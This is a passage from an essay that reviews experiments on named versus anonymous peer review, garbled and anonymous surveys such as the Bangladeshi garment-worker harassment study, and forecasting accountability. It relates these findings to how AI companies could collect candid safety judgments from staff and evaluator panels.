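Naming reviewers had a larger effect on their recommendations. In the psychiatry trial, reviewers advised rejecting 33% of papers when unnamed and 18% when named. In the Danish trial, unnamed reviewers advised rejecting 15% of papers outright, and named reviewers 2.5%. The two groups' average recommendations in that trial did not differ significantly, though, because both were equally likely to advise publishing a paper unchanged.

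The *BMJ* results were weaker. In the 1999 trial, anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 48% of papers, about 8 percentage points more than named reviewers, but the difference could be due to chance. In the 2010 trial, telling reviewers that their reviews might appear online made no significant difference to their recommendations, but both groups already had to reveal their names to the papers' authors.

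Bruce and colleagues estimated that naming reviewers multiplies the odds of a recommendation to reject by 0.56 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.94), though results varied a lot between journals. If unnamed reviewers would recommend rejecting 40% of papers, named ones would recommend rejecting about 27%, but the figure might be anywhere from 18% to 39%.

These figures don't show whether named reviewers judge worse. Of 100 papers like those in the psychiatry trial, unnamed reviewers would reject 33 and named reviewers 18. The 15 that only unnamed reviewers would reject may be flawed papers that named reviewers were afraid to reject, or sound papers that unnamed reviewers would have dismissed too quickly. None of the trials that Bruce and colleagues collected checked whether a recommendation to reject matched the quality of the published study.

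The researchers in the psychiatry trial also asked reviewers to put all their comments in the report and not to send the editor a private letter. Reviewers often use such letters to be blunter than they are in the report the authors see. The trial may therefore overstate how much candor an editor loses when reviewers sign their reports but can still write to the editor privately.

### Who agrees to be named

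Naming reviewers can also change who agrees to review. In the 1999 *BMJ* trial, 35% of reviewers declined to review when the journal wanted to name them to authors, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from almost zero to 24 percentage points. Only nine of the 44 who declined in the named group said their main reason was opposition to open review.

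In the 2010 trial, 55% of the reviewers the journal approached declined. They learned of the possible online posting when the journal asked them, so some may have declined because of it. But the journal asked everyone on the same terms, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many did.

Refusals also make the quality results harder to interpret. In the 1999 trial, the *BMJ* replaced reviewers who declined, so the named group included only people who didn't mind being named. The 2010 trial randomised only reviewers who were willing to have their signed reports published. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that such people may write more careful reports anyway, and that the policy might have a larger effect on reviewers in general.

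About a quarter of the psychiatry journal's reviewers refused to take part or didn't reply to the invitation. The journal went on using those who refused, and their reviews averaged 2.78 for quality, worse than either group in the trial. Losing them by requiring signatures might have done the journal little harm. A safety team can't assume the same of its engineers, because one who refuses to sign a warning may be the person who knows the most about the problem.

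Optional signing makes the effect of signing harder to judge. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), McNutt and colleagues randomised whether reviewers saw the authors' names but let them choose whether to sign. About 43% signed, and signing had no link with quality. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open science, reports that signed reviews were 15% longer on average at a publisher that made signing optional. Neither finding shows the effect of signing, because reviewers may sign when they are proud of a report or have something pleasant to say. In *Revealing Peer Reviewer Identities Could Introduce Bias*, Tenn reports an analysis that found reviewers were more likely to sign positive reviews. If signing were optional on a safety panel, readers could therefore take a missing name as a hint that the verdict was negative.

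Journals have weighed these drawbacks differently. The *BMJ* adopted open review after its trials, and PLOS, a scientific publisher, credits the 1999 trial with starting that change. *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review...* reports that the publisher of *BMC Medicine* stopped naming the journal's reviewers in May 2020, hoping to recruit them more easily.

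### Hiding reviewers from one another

Reviewers may also hold back in front of each other. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Three or four reviewers judged each paper separately and then discussed it on an online forum, and a more senior meta-reviewer then made the decision. The meta-reviewer always knew the reviewers' names, and the papers' authors never learned them. The trial randomised only whether reviewers could see each other's names.

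The conference received 701 papers. After withdrawals, 322 remained in the group with hidden names and 310 in the group with visible names. Each group had 289 reviewers.

Reviewers posted slightly more when their names were hidden, averaging 0.53 posts for each paper they reviewed, compared with 0.46 when their names were visible. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Senior reviewers accounted for the extra posts, averaging 0.49 when their names were hidden and 0.40 when they were visible. Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both groups (0.58 and 0.57).

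To measure influence, Rastogi and colleagues took papers with both junior and senior reviewers, 242 papers in each group, and compared the final decision with the scores reviewers gave before the discussion. The reviewer with the highest score counted as closest to the decision if the conference accepted the paper, and the reviewer with the lowest score if it rejected the paper. The closest reviewers were all senior for 50% of papers and all junior for 25% when names were visible, compared with 40% and 29% when names were hidden.

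In both groups, the meta-reviewers knew who was senior, so the difference probably arose in the discussion. Junior reviewers may have deferred to well-known colleagues, or well-known colleagues may have pressed harder. This fits the concern in theoretical work that people who care about their reputation stop saying what they privately believe.

But greater senior influence isn't necessarily a fault, because senior reviewers may be right more often. The conference accepted almost the same share of papers in both groups, and nobody knows which decisions were correct. The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers calculated a 4% probability of so large a difference arising by chance, but they made eight comparisons between the groups, five of them on survey questions. If hiding names had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test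 about a third of the time.

Hiding reviewers' names did not make the discussion ruder. The researchers had a language model rate each post's politeness from 1 to 5 many times and averaged the results, because the ratings were noisy. The average was 3.73 with hidden names and 3.71 with visible ones. Reviewers knew that the meta-reviewer could see who they were, which may have kept them civil.

In a survey after the discussion, reviewers with visible names said they felt slightly more comfortable giving their opinions, 4.10 out of 5 compared with 3.85 for those with hidden names, but the difference could easily be chance. The 159 reviewers and meta-reviewers who gave a general preference leaned slightly towards hidden names, with an average of 0.35 on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the safety to speak freely as the most important consideration and politeness as the least important. Only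 about a fifth of those invited answered the survey, and they may not be typical.

Twelve of 167 respondents (7%) said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names. Eleven of those cases happened at other conferences or journals. Some respondents described reviewers who passed their colleagues' names to the authors, which could expose those colleagues to pressure for a favourable verdict. Hiding reviewers' names from each other makes this harder but not impossible. An author who also serves as a reviewer may recognise a colleague's writing style, and well-known researchers sometimes reveal who they are to sway the discussion. Names can also leak by accident, as they did in 2025.

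In a 2025 summary, *Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*, Rastogi and colleagues describe the differences as small but favouring hidden names. They add that later computer science conferences have used the results and moved further towards hiding reviewers' identities from one another.

### What the results on quality can show

The journal trials are good evidence that naming reviewers does not greatly change how thorough and helpful their reports are. Several were large enough to detect a difference that editors would care about, and they didn't find one. The 1998 *BMJ* trial also included reviewers who didn't know about the study, and their reviews were no different, so it is unlikely that a difference was hidden by everyone behaving better because researchers were watching.

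Van Rooyen and colleagues warned in 1999 that their quality score can't measure accuracy, so a reviewer could earn a high score with mistaken criticisms. Godlee's trial came closest to measuring accuracy because the researchers knew what was wrong with the paper. But it used a single paper, nearly half of the reviewers never replied, and a reviewer can find a weakness and still make the wrong decision about it.

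Charness and colleagues use a simple model that helps to explain why accuracy matters so much. They treat a reviewer's verdict s as the sum of three parts:

s = q + b + ε

Here q is the paper's true quality, b is the reviewer's bias and ε is random error, which shrinks when the reviewer works harder. Naming reviewers may reduce the random error, because they get some credit for a good report. It may also increase the bias, because a reviewer may fear a powerful author or hope for a favour in return.

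An editor could correct for uniform leniency among named reviewers by setting a higher bar, but their leniency is likely to depend on who the author is, and the editor can't easily tell whether praise reflects good work or fear of its author. Suppose the random error in verdicts has a variance of 1.0, and naming reviewers makes them careful enough to cut it to 0.9. If naming also adds a bias that varies between verdicts with a variance of 0.2, the total variance rises to 1.1, making the verdicts less informative even though the reports are more careful.

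The review quality scores in the trials mainly reflect how careful reviewers were. Their recommendations reflect the paper's quality along with the reviewer's bias and error, and researchers can't separate these without knowing which papers were good. Recommendations could therefore become more or less accurate while the review quality scores stayed the same.

### From journals to safety judgments

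The trials weaken the argument that people work much harder on a judgment when their name is on it. But they tested the effect of being named more than the effect of being held accountable. Reviewers whose names went to the authors could expect a little credit or embarrassment, but they seldom had to answer questions about their reports and gained or lost almost nothing if their judgments proved right or wrong. A red-teamer whose next contract depends on a record of finding real flaws has a much stronger reason to be careful, and the trials provide little evidence about that kind of incentive.

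The trials also involved little retaliation. When the *BMJ* began naming reviewers, it invited authors and reviewers to report any resulting harm in confidence, and received one report in nearly five years. van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that general medicine draws on so many reviewers that feuds are less likely than in a small field. Charness and colleagues raise the same concern about economics, which is much smaller than medicine. In their survey of 802 experimental and behavioural economists, 23% thought that naming senior reviewers would help improve reports, and 60% did not.

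AI safety is also a small field, and a few companies control much of the employment, funding and access to models, so naming reviewers could soften their verdicts more than it does at journals. Lenient reviews also have different consequences, because a journal can correct or retract a flawed paper, but a company that releases a dangerous AI model may not be able to undo the harm.

The largest gap in the trials is that the decision-makers knew who the reviewers were. Journal editors knew who had written the unsigned reviews, and the meta-reviewers at the AI conference could see every name. The trials are therefore relevant to whether to publish a red-teamer's name, or show it to the company whose model is under test, when someone else makes the decision. They don't show whether a company's staff would speak more freely if the officer who decides on a release could not find out who had said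 what.

The conference trial is the closest match for an evaluator panel because it involved AI researchers discussing a shared decision. A panel could copy its design with little effort by collecting separate grades first and hiding members' names from each other during the discussion. The organiser would still know who said what and could ask for reasons. But members of a panel of seven might soon recognise each other by their arguments, and the trial is only modest evidence that hiding names changes the outcome.

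An AI company could get more direct evidence by adapting Godlee's method. It could put known errors into a draft risk assessment, randomly assign reviewers to sign their comments or remain anonymous, and count the errors each group finds. If it also included some drafts without serious errors and asked reviewers whether the model was safe to release, it could see whether signing made them too lenient or merely less harsh.

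## Experiments on anonymous, confidential and deliberately noisy surveys

In the journal trials, editors always knew who had written an unsigned review. Survey researchers can hide respondents' identities even from the people who collect the answers. They use experiments to test whether people admit more when nobody can trace them, and whether those answers are also more accurate. Accuracy is much harder to study because researchers need an independent way of knowing the truth.

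### Do people admit more?

In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates. For 79 of them, they had independent evidence of whether the student had cheated. Of those who had, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity. At those rates, if 40 students in a class of 100 had cheated, a confidential survey would find about 10 of them and an anonymous survey about 30. Telling students that a behaviour was common or rare made no difference to what they admitted.

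The effect is very large, but it comes from a small number of students at a time when admitting to cheating could presumably have had serious consequences for them. A mailed survey of American veterans gave a much less clear result. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) wrote to 324 men who had served during the Gulf War of 1990–91 and later applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. The 25-page questionnaire covered sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health.

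The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy. In the confidential group, the questionnaire carried a visible code that identified him. In the envelope group, only the return envelope carried the code, and staff separated the envelope from the questionnaire on arrival. In the anonymous group, neither the questionnaire nor the envelope had an identifying code, and each man posted a separate card to show that he had replied.

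Researchers can't normally tell how people who answer an anonymous survey differ from those who don't. Murdoch and colleagues worked around this by hiding a short code in the return address on each questionnaire. The code gave a few facts about the veteran from official records, such as whether he was at least 50 and whether he had served in the Army. The same code could match hundreds of thousands of veterans.

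| | Confidential | Envelope | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| Reported any sexual abuse | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| Reported childhood physical abuse | 57% | 59% | 76% |
| Answers indicated depression | 51% | 48% | 35% |
| Received disability benefits, according to records | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Said they received disability benefits | 75% | 71% | 59% |

Privacy had no clear effect on how many men replied or on how many of the sensitive questions they answered. Payment mattered more, with 68% replying when the researchers paid them $20, compared with 53% for $10.

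Disclosure did not rise steadily with privacy. Men in the envelope group reported sexual abuse more than twice as often as men in the other two groups, and men with full anonymity reported it least. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance on one question, but Murdoch and colleagues compared the groups on 11 kinds of sensitive information. If privacy made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of at least one result this extreme.

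The groups also differed in who replied. In the envelope group, 65% of the men who replied had visited a veterans' clinic for mental health care in the past year, compared with 35% of those who didn't reply. In the anonymous group, the figures were 33% and 45%. A promise of privacy can change survey results without making anyone more honest, because it changes who sends the form back. If people with painful experiences usually avoid surveys, a promise that brings them in makes the results more accurate. But if it makes them more likely to reply than everyone else, the survey will overstate how common such experiences are.

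The disability records allow a rough check on accuracy. In every group, fewer men said they received benefits than the records showed. The gap was widest under full anonymity, at 21 percentage points, compared with 15 in the confidential group and 12 in the envelope group. Each group had fewer than 70 replies, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that anonymity made the answers more accurate.

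Employees may not notice a change in how a survey identifies them. In *Effects of Personalized Versus Generic Implementation of an Intra-Organizational Online Survey*, Mueller, Straatmann and colleagues (2014) ran a field experiment with 815 employees. Some received a personal invitation and a password, while others received a general invitation and needed no password. The two groups felt about equally anonymous, were about equally likely to respond and gave similar answers, including in their written comments.

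The general link did not make employees feel more anonymous, so the experiment can't show what they would say if they did. It therefore doesn't show that passwords do no harm. In both cases, employees may have trusted the organisation or assumed that it could identify them. Either way, an AI company that only removes the login from its staff survey shouldn't expect much more candor.

### Are anonymous answers more accurate?

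Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues suspected that anonymity makes people careless, because nobody can hold them accountable for their answers. They tested this by tracking what students did and then asking the students about it (Jarrett, 2012, *Anonymity may spoil the accuracy of data collected through questionnaires*).

In the first experiment, dozens of undergraduates spent 45 minutes researching the mountain pygmy possum online. A researcher then made a show of deleting each student's search history, but hidden software had already recorded every site. Next, the students filled in a questionnaire about the sites they had visited and their internet habits in general. Half wrote their names and other personal details at the top, and the other half left that part blank.

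The anonymous students admitted to more embarrassing habits, such as looking at pornography, but they were less accurate about which sites they had just visited. Many of them also gave less varied answers towards the end, which suggests they were thinking less as they got tired.

In two further experiments, students could eat M&Ms and jelly beans while they filled in questionnaires, and then had to say how many they had eaten. Anonymous students were again less accurate, even when they were promised anonymity only after they had finished eating. The promise must therefore have affected how those students answered, not how much they ate or how closely they kept count.

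Jarrett reports the direction of these effects but not their size, which makes it hard to weigh the lost accuracy against the extra candor. Lelkes and colleagues were cautious about generalizing their results. College students often fill in questionnaires to meet a course requirement, and for them a guarantee of anonymity "may serve to sanction half-hearted survey completion". The researchers thought people who speak to an interviewer in confidence might behave differently.

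The cheating study and the possum study can be reconciled because they asked students for different kinds of information. Students who have cheated know it, and the main obstacle to a correct answer is the danger of admitting it. Students who have spent 45 minutes reading about a possum have little to hide, but remembering where they read it takes some effort. Anonymity removes the danger but also part of the reason to make an effort, so it should help most with facts that people remember easily but are reluctant to admit.

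Carelessness can also look like candor. Suppose 5% of people have done something embarrassing and would all admit it, but one respondent in ten doesn't read the question and picks "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will then record "yes" for 9.5% of them:

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 50% = 9.5%

The reported rate has nearly doubled, although nobody has become more honest. Random answering could also partly explain why anonymous students admitted to more embarrassing habits, since Lelkes and colleagues had no record of what the students did at home. It can hardly explain the result on cheating, because even if every anonymous student who had cheated had answered at random, only about half of them would have said "yes", and 74% did.

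### Hard garbling in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory, at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. The workers had good reason to fear their managers, and the company wanted to learn how they were treated and use the findings in its staff policies. The researchers chose workers at two of its plants, and interviewers from a Bangladeshi research institute phoned them outside working hours, at a time when they could talk in private.

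The interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers, or 63% of those they tried to survey. Most of the others couldn't be reached by phone, probably because the company's list of numbers was out of date. The researchers dropped 101 interviews by one interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers, and one with a worker under 18, which left 2,143. About four in five of these workers were women, and the average worker had fewer than seven years of schooling.

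Each worker heard three lists of actions and said, for each list, whether their supervisor had done any of those things to them in the past year. The first list covered threats, the second physical harassment such as hitting or tripping, and the third sexual harassment, from sexual remarks to demands for sexual favours. A "yes" didn't reveal which action on the list the worker meant.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,176 of the 2,245 workers to direct questions and the other 1,069 to hard garbling at a rate of about 20%. The interviewer explained the scheme and told workers that at least one in every five recorded answers would be "yes". The interviewer still heard each worker's real answer, so the survey was confidential, with noise in its records, but not anonymous.

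The trial also varied whether interviewers built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and whether the survey asked workers about their production team and their supervisor's name.

In the comparison group, interviewers asked direct questions, did not build rapport and recorded each worker's team. In this group, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised these reporting rates by 45%, 290% and 271% respectively. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

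| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the comparison group | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Change with hard garbling | +4.5 (1.5) | +4.4 (1.2) | +4.8 (1.1) |
| Change with team identifiers removed | +1.0 (2.5) | +2.8 (1.8) | +0.5 (2.0) |
| Change with rapport | +1.1 (2.0) | −0.9 (2.0) | +1.9 (1.8) |

The two largest percentages look dramatic partly because the starting rates were so low. In a comparison group of about 400 workers, 1.5% is six people. When Boudreau and colleagues instead pooled everyone who had answered direct questions, the rate for physical harassment was 1.9%, compared with 5.7% under hard garbling. For sexual harassment, the rates were 2.8% and 7.7%. Reports roughly tripled on that comparison, which is still a very large effect for a change in how software records answers.

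Rapport made no clear difference overall. It may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women and some men found the small talk suspicious. Garbling also seemed to work better when the survey added rapport and didn't ask about the worker's team, but the evidence was convincing only for threats. It would make sense for trust to strengthen the effect, since workers have to believe that the software does what the interviewer says.

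### Why deleting the team didn't do the same

Removing team identifiers did not significantly increase reports of any kind, although this is how many organisations would try to protect their staff. Boudreau and colleagues' model helps to explain the difference. In simplified form, a worker's fear of reporting depends on two things multiplied together:

expected harm = chance that the record leaks × harm if it does

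Leaving out the team lowers the first term by making it harder to trace a leaked record to the worker. Garbling lowers the second, because even a record with the worker's name on it no longer proves that they complained. The interviewers were calling numbers that the company had supplied, so a worker could reasonably suspect that someone could link the answers to them, whatever the form left out. Garbling offers some protection even to a worker who assumes that their answers will be leaked and traced to them.

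The trial shows that garbling worked, but the evidence that removing team identifiers didn't is weaker than the headline results suggest. Fewer workers took the version without identifiers, so the estimates of its effects are imprecise. For threats and physical harassment, the 95% confidence intervals include increases as large as those from garbling. The interval for sexual harassment narrowly excludes such an increase.

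Deleting the labels also prevented the company from seeing how complaints were spread across teams. Where the survey had kept the team labels, Boudreau and colleagues estimated from the garbled answers that at least one respondent had reported threats in 72% of teams, sexual harassment in 40% and physical harassment in 25%. The company couldn't solve a problem that widespread by firing a few bad supervisors.

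They also found that victims were often the only ones in their team. In teams where someone reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8% chance that a second respondent did too, compared with 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. A rule that required two complaints before an investigation would therefore miss most cases. Victims may be less isolated than this implies, though, because only about seven of an average team's 53 members were in this part of the survey.

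An AI company would face the same choice. If a staff survey doesn't record which team each person is on, the company can't tell whether ten worried answers come from ten different teams or all from the team that tests models for biological weapons risks.

### Were the extra reports true?

Nobody could check the workers' answers against what their supervisors had done. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers did not invent harassment, because reporting it carries so much stigma. If they are right, every additional report brings the total closer to the truth. They point to another survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in which 20% said they had seen physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, but a gap that wide suggests many victims keep quiet when asked directly.

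The increase could also have come from a small group of workers who misunderstood the scheme and said "yes" to everything. That would raise reports of all three kinds of harassment by similar amounts. The increase was between 4 and 5 percentage points for each kind, even though the researchers had expected threats to be the easiest to report and sexual harassment the hardest.

The survey included two questions to test whether workers understood the scheme. About 9% got at least one wrong, and these workers were slightly more likely to report harassment. Boudreau and colleagues repeated the analysis with every recorded answer from these workers set to "no". The increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained clear, so the confusion these questions detected can explain only a small part of the effect.

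Garbling might also have made workers more trusting in general. The interviewer told them that the system made it "safe to report an issue", which could reassure people even if they ignored the rest of the explanation. To test this, the survey left the last sensitive question ungarbled for everyone. It asked whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled group said "yes" about as often as the others, so they seem to have noticed that the protection no longer applied.

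Some workers might have used the cover of garbling to falsely accuse a supervisor whose job they wanted. The factories generally expected supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, so these false reports should have come mainly from workers who met that standard. Boudreau and colleagues found no such pattern. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the garbling from that of the reassuring words that accompanied it.

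A later trial is designed to do that. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, set out a plan to survey 5,377 workers at factories that supply an international clothing company, beginning in late December 2025. The trial compares direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, and keeps the reassurances to each group as similar as possible. If workers respond to the amount of protection, they should report more at 20%. If 1% works just as well, they may value any deniability, however small, or may not understand the numbers. A company would then have reason to prefer the lower rate, because it makes the results much more precise.

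The plan also includes a question with a known answer. Interviewers ask whether an accident at the factory has killed anyone, and the researchers compare the replies with newspaper reports. If garbling leads more workers to report deaths that never happened, some of the extra harassment reports are probably false as well. According to the plan, the researchers had already reproduced their main result in a separate community survey and a pilot.

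### Where laboratory results departed from theory

Chassang and Zehnder tested hard garbling in the laboratory and found that it brought out more information than direct questions, as their theory predicted. They also predicted that randomised response, in which respondents add the noise themselves, would do no better than direct questions, but it did much better.

This seems to be because people need time to work out how to protect themselves. In further experiments, Chassang and Zehnder let participants learn from others' experiences, and the participants' behaviour moved closer to the theory's predictions. Randomised response may therefore work well in a single survey of strangers but fail in a company that repeats it before every product release, where staff can learn from each other. Hard garbling kept its advantage after participants had learned from others.

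The laboratory results also cast some doubt on the assumption that nobody makes false accusations. Researchers can measure how much a survey design improves reporting by comparing the answers that different designs produce. Some participants made false accusations, which introduced a small but persistent bias into that comparison.

Randomised response made participants more truthful in the experiment by Blume and colleagues, but the answers as a whole revealed less about who had something to report, because the noise hid more than the extra honesty revealed. The researchers' theory had predicted that the information would stay the same or increase. A company that chooses a noisy survey should consider how much it expects to learn from the recorded answers, as well as how many people will answer honestly.

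### From personal experience to forecasts of risk

An employee who believes that an AI model is dangerous may have as much to fear from saying so as a garment worker has from reporting an abusive supervisor, and may need the same kind of protection. The results on deniability are relevant to that fear, but they provide much less evidence about whether the employee is right.

A worker knows whether a supervisor hit them, but an engineer who says that a model could help someone build a weapon is making a judgment, and may be honest but mistaken. If a garbled survey shows that 30% of staff think a model is too dangerous to release, the company has learned what staff believe, not that there is a 30% chance of disaster. More candid answers won't correct a mistake that most of the staff share.

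Estimating how much a model speeds up research also takes effort, because it should involve looking at test results and thinking about cases where the model failed. That is more like recalling a list of websites than admitting to cheating, so the experiments by Lelkes and colleagues suggest that anonymity could make such estimates worse. But the participants were students with little at stake, and engineers who care about the answer may take the question seriously even without their names attached.

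The assumption that false reports are rare is also weaker for surveys about AI safety. Stigma discourages people from falsely reporting harassment, but an employee who wants the company to slow down may exaggerate a risk, while one who owns shares may play it down. A survey that makes employees feel safe could increase both honest and exaggerated warnings, so the company can't assume that the design that produces the most warnings is the most accurate.

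How the company acts on the answers should depend on how noisy they are. In VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the Bangladesh researchers suggest that a garbled report could justify sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing their work more closely, but that firing the manager would require an investigation. Similarly, a rise in garbled warnings about an AI model might justify another round of tests or a short delay, and the company could base its final decision on the test results.

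A staff survey could also handle different kinds of question differently. Hard garbling is well suited to a question like "Has anyone pressed you to leave a bad result out of a report?" if enough people take part, because employees know the answer but may be afraid to give it. Answering "How likely is this model to succeed at a month-long research project?" takes effort and an explanation. An estimate is probably worth more there if the company can question the person who gave it, provided that they won't lose their job for an unwelcome answer.

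## Forecasting: accountability experiments and pseudonymous platforms

An engineer can be held accountable for an estimate by being questioned about it or by having it checked against what happens. Forecasting researchers do the latter. They ask questions with clear deadlines, record the probability each person gives, and score it once the outcome is known. They can link the score to a user name as easily as to a legal name.

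### How a forecast earns a score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for a yes-or-no question is:

B = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Suppose Ana says there is a 90% chance that a company will release a new AI model by June, and Ben says 60%. If the company releases it, Ana scores 0.02 and Ben scores 0.32. If it doesn't, Ana scores 1.62 and Ben scores 0.72.

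Suppose Ana privately believed that the chance was 70%. If she said 90%, her expected score would be 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50. If she said 70%, it would be 0.42, and no other number does better. A forecaster who cares about their average score therefore has no reason to shade a forecast towards what everyone else expects, which is what the theory of reputation predicts experts will do. The incentive changes if only first place wins a prize, because someone who makes extreme forecasts and gets lucky will usually finish ahead of the honest forecasters.

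A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance was 70%, Ben's forecast was better than Ana's, with an expected score of 0.44 against her 0.50, but Ana will still beat him seven times in ten. Judging who forecasts well takes many questions.

### When having to answer for a judgment helps

Scoring is only one form of accountability. Psychologists have more often told people that they would have to explain their judgments, to see whether they thought harder. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that the benefits depend on fairly demanding conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose view they don't know. They should also believe that the audience is well informed,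 wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the judgment than about which answer they gave.

People tend to agree with their audience when they know what it thinks, and to look for arguments in their own defence when they have already committed themselves. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. Few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are met when an engineer has to explain a risk estimate to an executive with a launch date in mind, and putting a name on the estimate won't meet the rest.

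The largest test of accountability in forecasting took place in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory or North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability:

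- For *outcome* accountability, only the accuracy of the forecasts counted.
- For *process* accountability, the researchers scored how people worked. Half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters elsewhere in the tournament, who rated the written explanations without seeing who had written them.
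- *Hybrid* accountability gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

The table compares the groups' average forecasts. The last column converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to put on the right answer to every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Accountability | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
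| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| None (separate comparison group) | 0.41 | 55% |

The gap between outcome and process accountability is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, and it was even smaller for individual forecasters. The gap between some accountability and none is larger but less trustworthy, because the group without accountability was recruited separately, used a different platform and got neither training nor feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since it made no detectable difference among forecasters who were accountable for outcomes, but the other differences might.

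One benefit of process accountability was more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their forecasts after seeing 10.6% of the explanations from the process group, compared with 8.2% of those from the outcome group. About 85% of the changes were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation. A decision-maker who needs reasons as well as a forecast might therefore prefer the hybrid, which came close to the best result on both.

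These results seem to conflict with Lerner and Tetlock's advice to ask about process. Time may explain the difference, since most laboratory studies last one session, whereas the tournament ran for ten months and gave people feedback on their accuracy. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. An AI company that surveys its staff once before a release shouldn't count on that advantage, because nobody has had time to learn from their mistakes.

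Accountability also does not help with every kind of question. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability (2017)*, a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that it generally did not improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made them worse. Many questions about AI risk are both highly random and politically charged.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how, without agreed measures of accuracy, critics blame intelligence agencies for failing to predict an attack and later for predicting a threat that wasn't there. An AI safety team could easily face the same blame, and a record of its forecasts would at least show whether it warned too often or too rarely.

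In the tournament, the researchers gave every forecaster a score and varied what it measured, but they did not test whether forecasters needed to give their names. The score could have had the same effect on a forecaster using an invented name, provided the forecaster cared about it. A decision-maker can also use a forecaster's record without knowing their name. Atanasov (2020) cites earlier tournament research in which giving more weight to people with better past results made the combined forecast more accurate. This weighting requires only each account's history.

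### Reasons without names

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts discuss a question without knowing who said what. A facilitator asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, then sends everyone a summary with no names. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The facilitator takes the average or median as the group's answer. Delphi is confidential rather than anonymous because the facilitator knows who gave each answer and can ask them follow-up questions.

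Gene Rowe and George Wright collected the experimental comparisons in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that talked openly in five studies, less accurate in one, and about the same in two. They also beat a simple average of people's separate estimates in 12 of 16 studies. But many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, which makes them weaker evidence about specialists arguing over a forecast.

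A later experiment gave a weaker result. In 2011 Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 people answer ten factual questions using one of four methods, including Delphi and face-to-face meetings. Delphi did better than meetings on two questions and equally well on the other eight, with no significant difference overall. Participants preferred meeting in person.

Even the favourable studies can't show that hiding names improved the results, because Delphi also stops people from interrupting each other, has everyone write down an estimate before hearing the others, and lets them change their minds without losing face. The trial at the 2022 AI conference is a cleaner test of anonymity because it only hid reviewers' names from each other, and it found modest effects. A safety panel could still reasonably use Delphi, since it is cheap and rarely seems to do worse than a meeting.

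### Records under invented names

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ranks forecasters by points under whatever user name they choose. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of the site's summer tournament in August 2026. A bot called "laertes" was first with 661 points, "benshindel" second with 621 and "Hippopotamus_bartholomeus" third with 588. Readers can compare these points even when a user name doesn't identify the forecaster, but a leaderboard can't show conflicts of interest. Readers know that de Neufville has been working with a company that enters bots in these tournaments only because he says so in a signed article.

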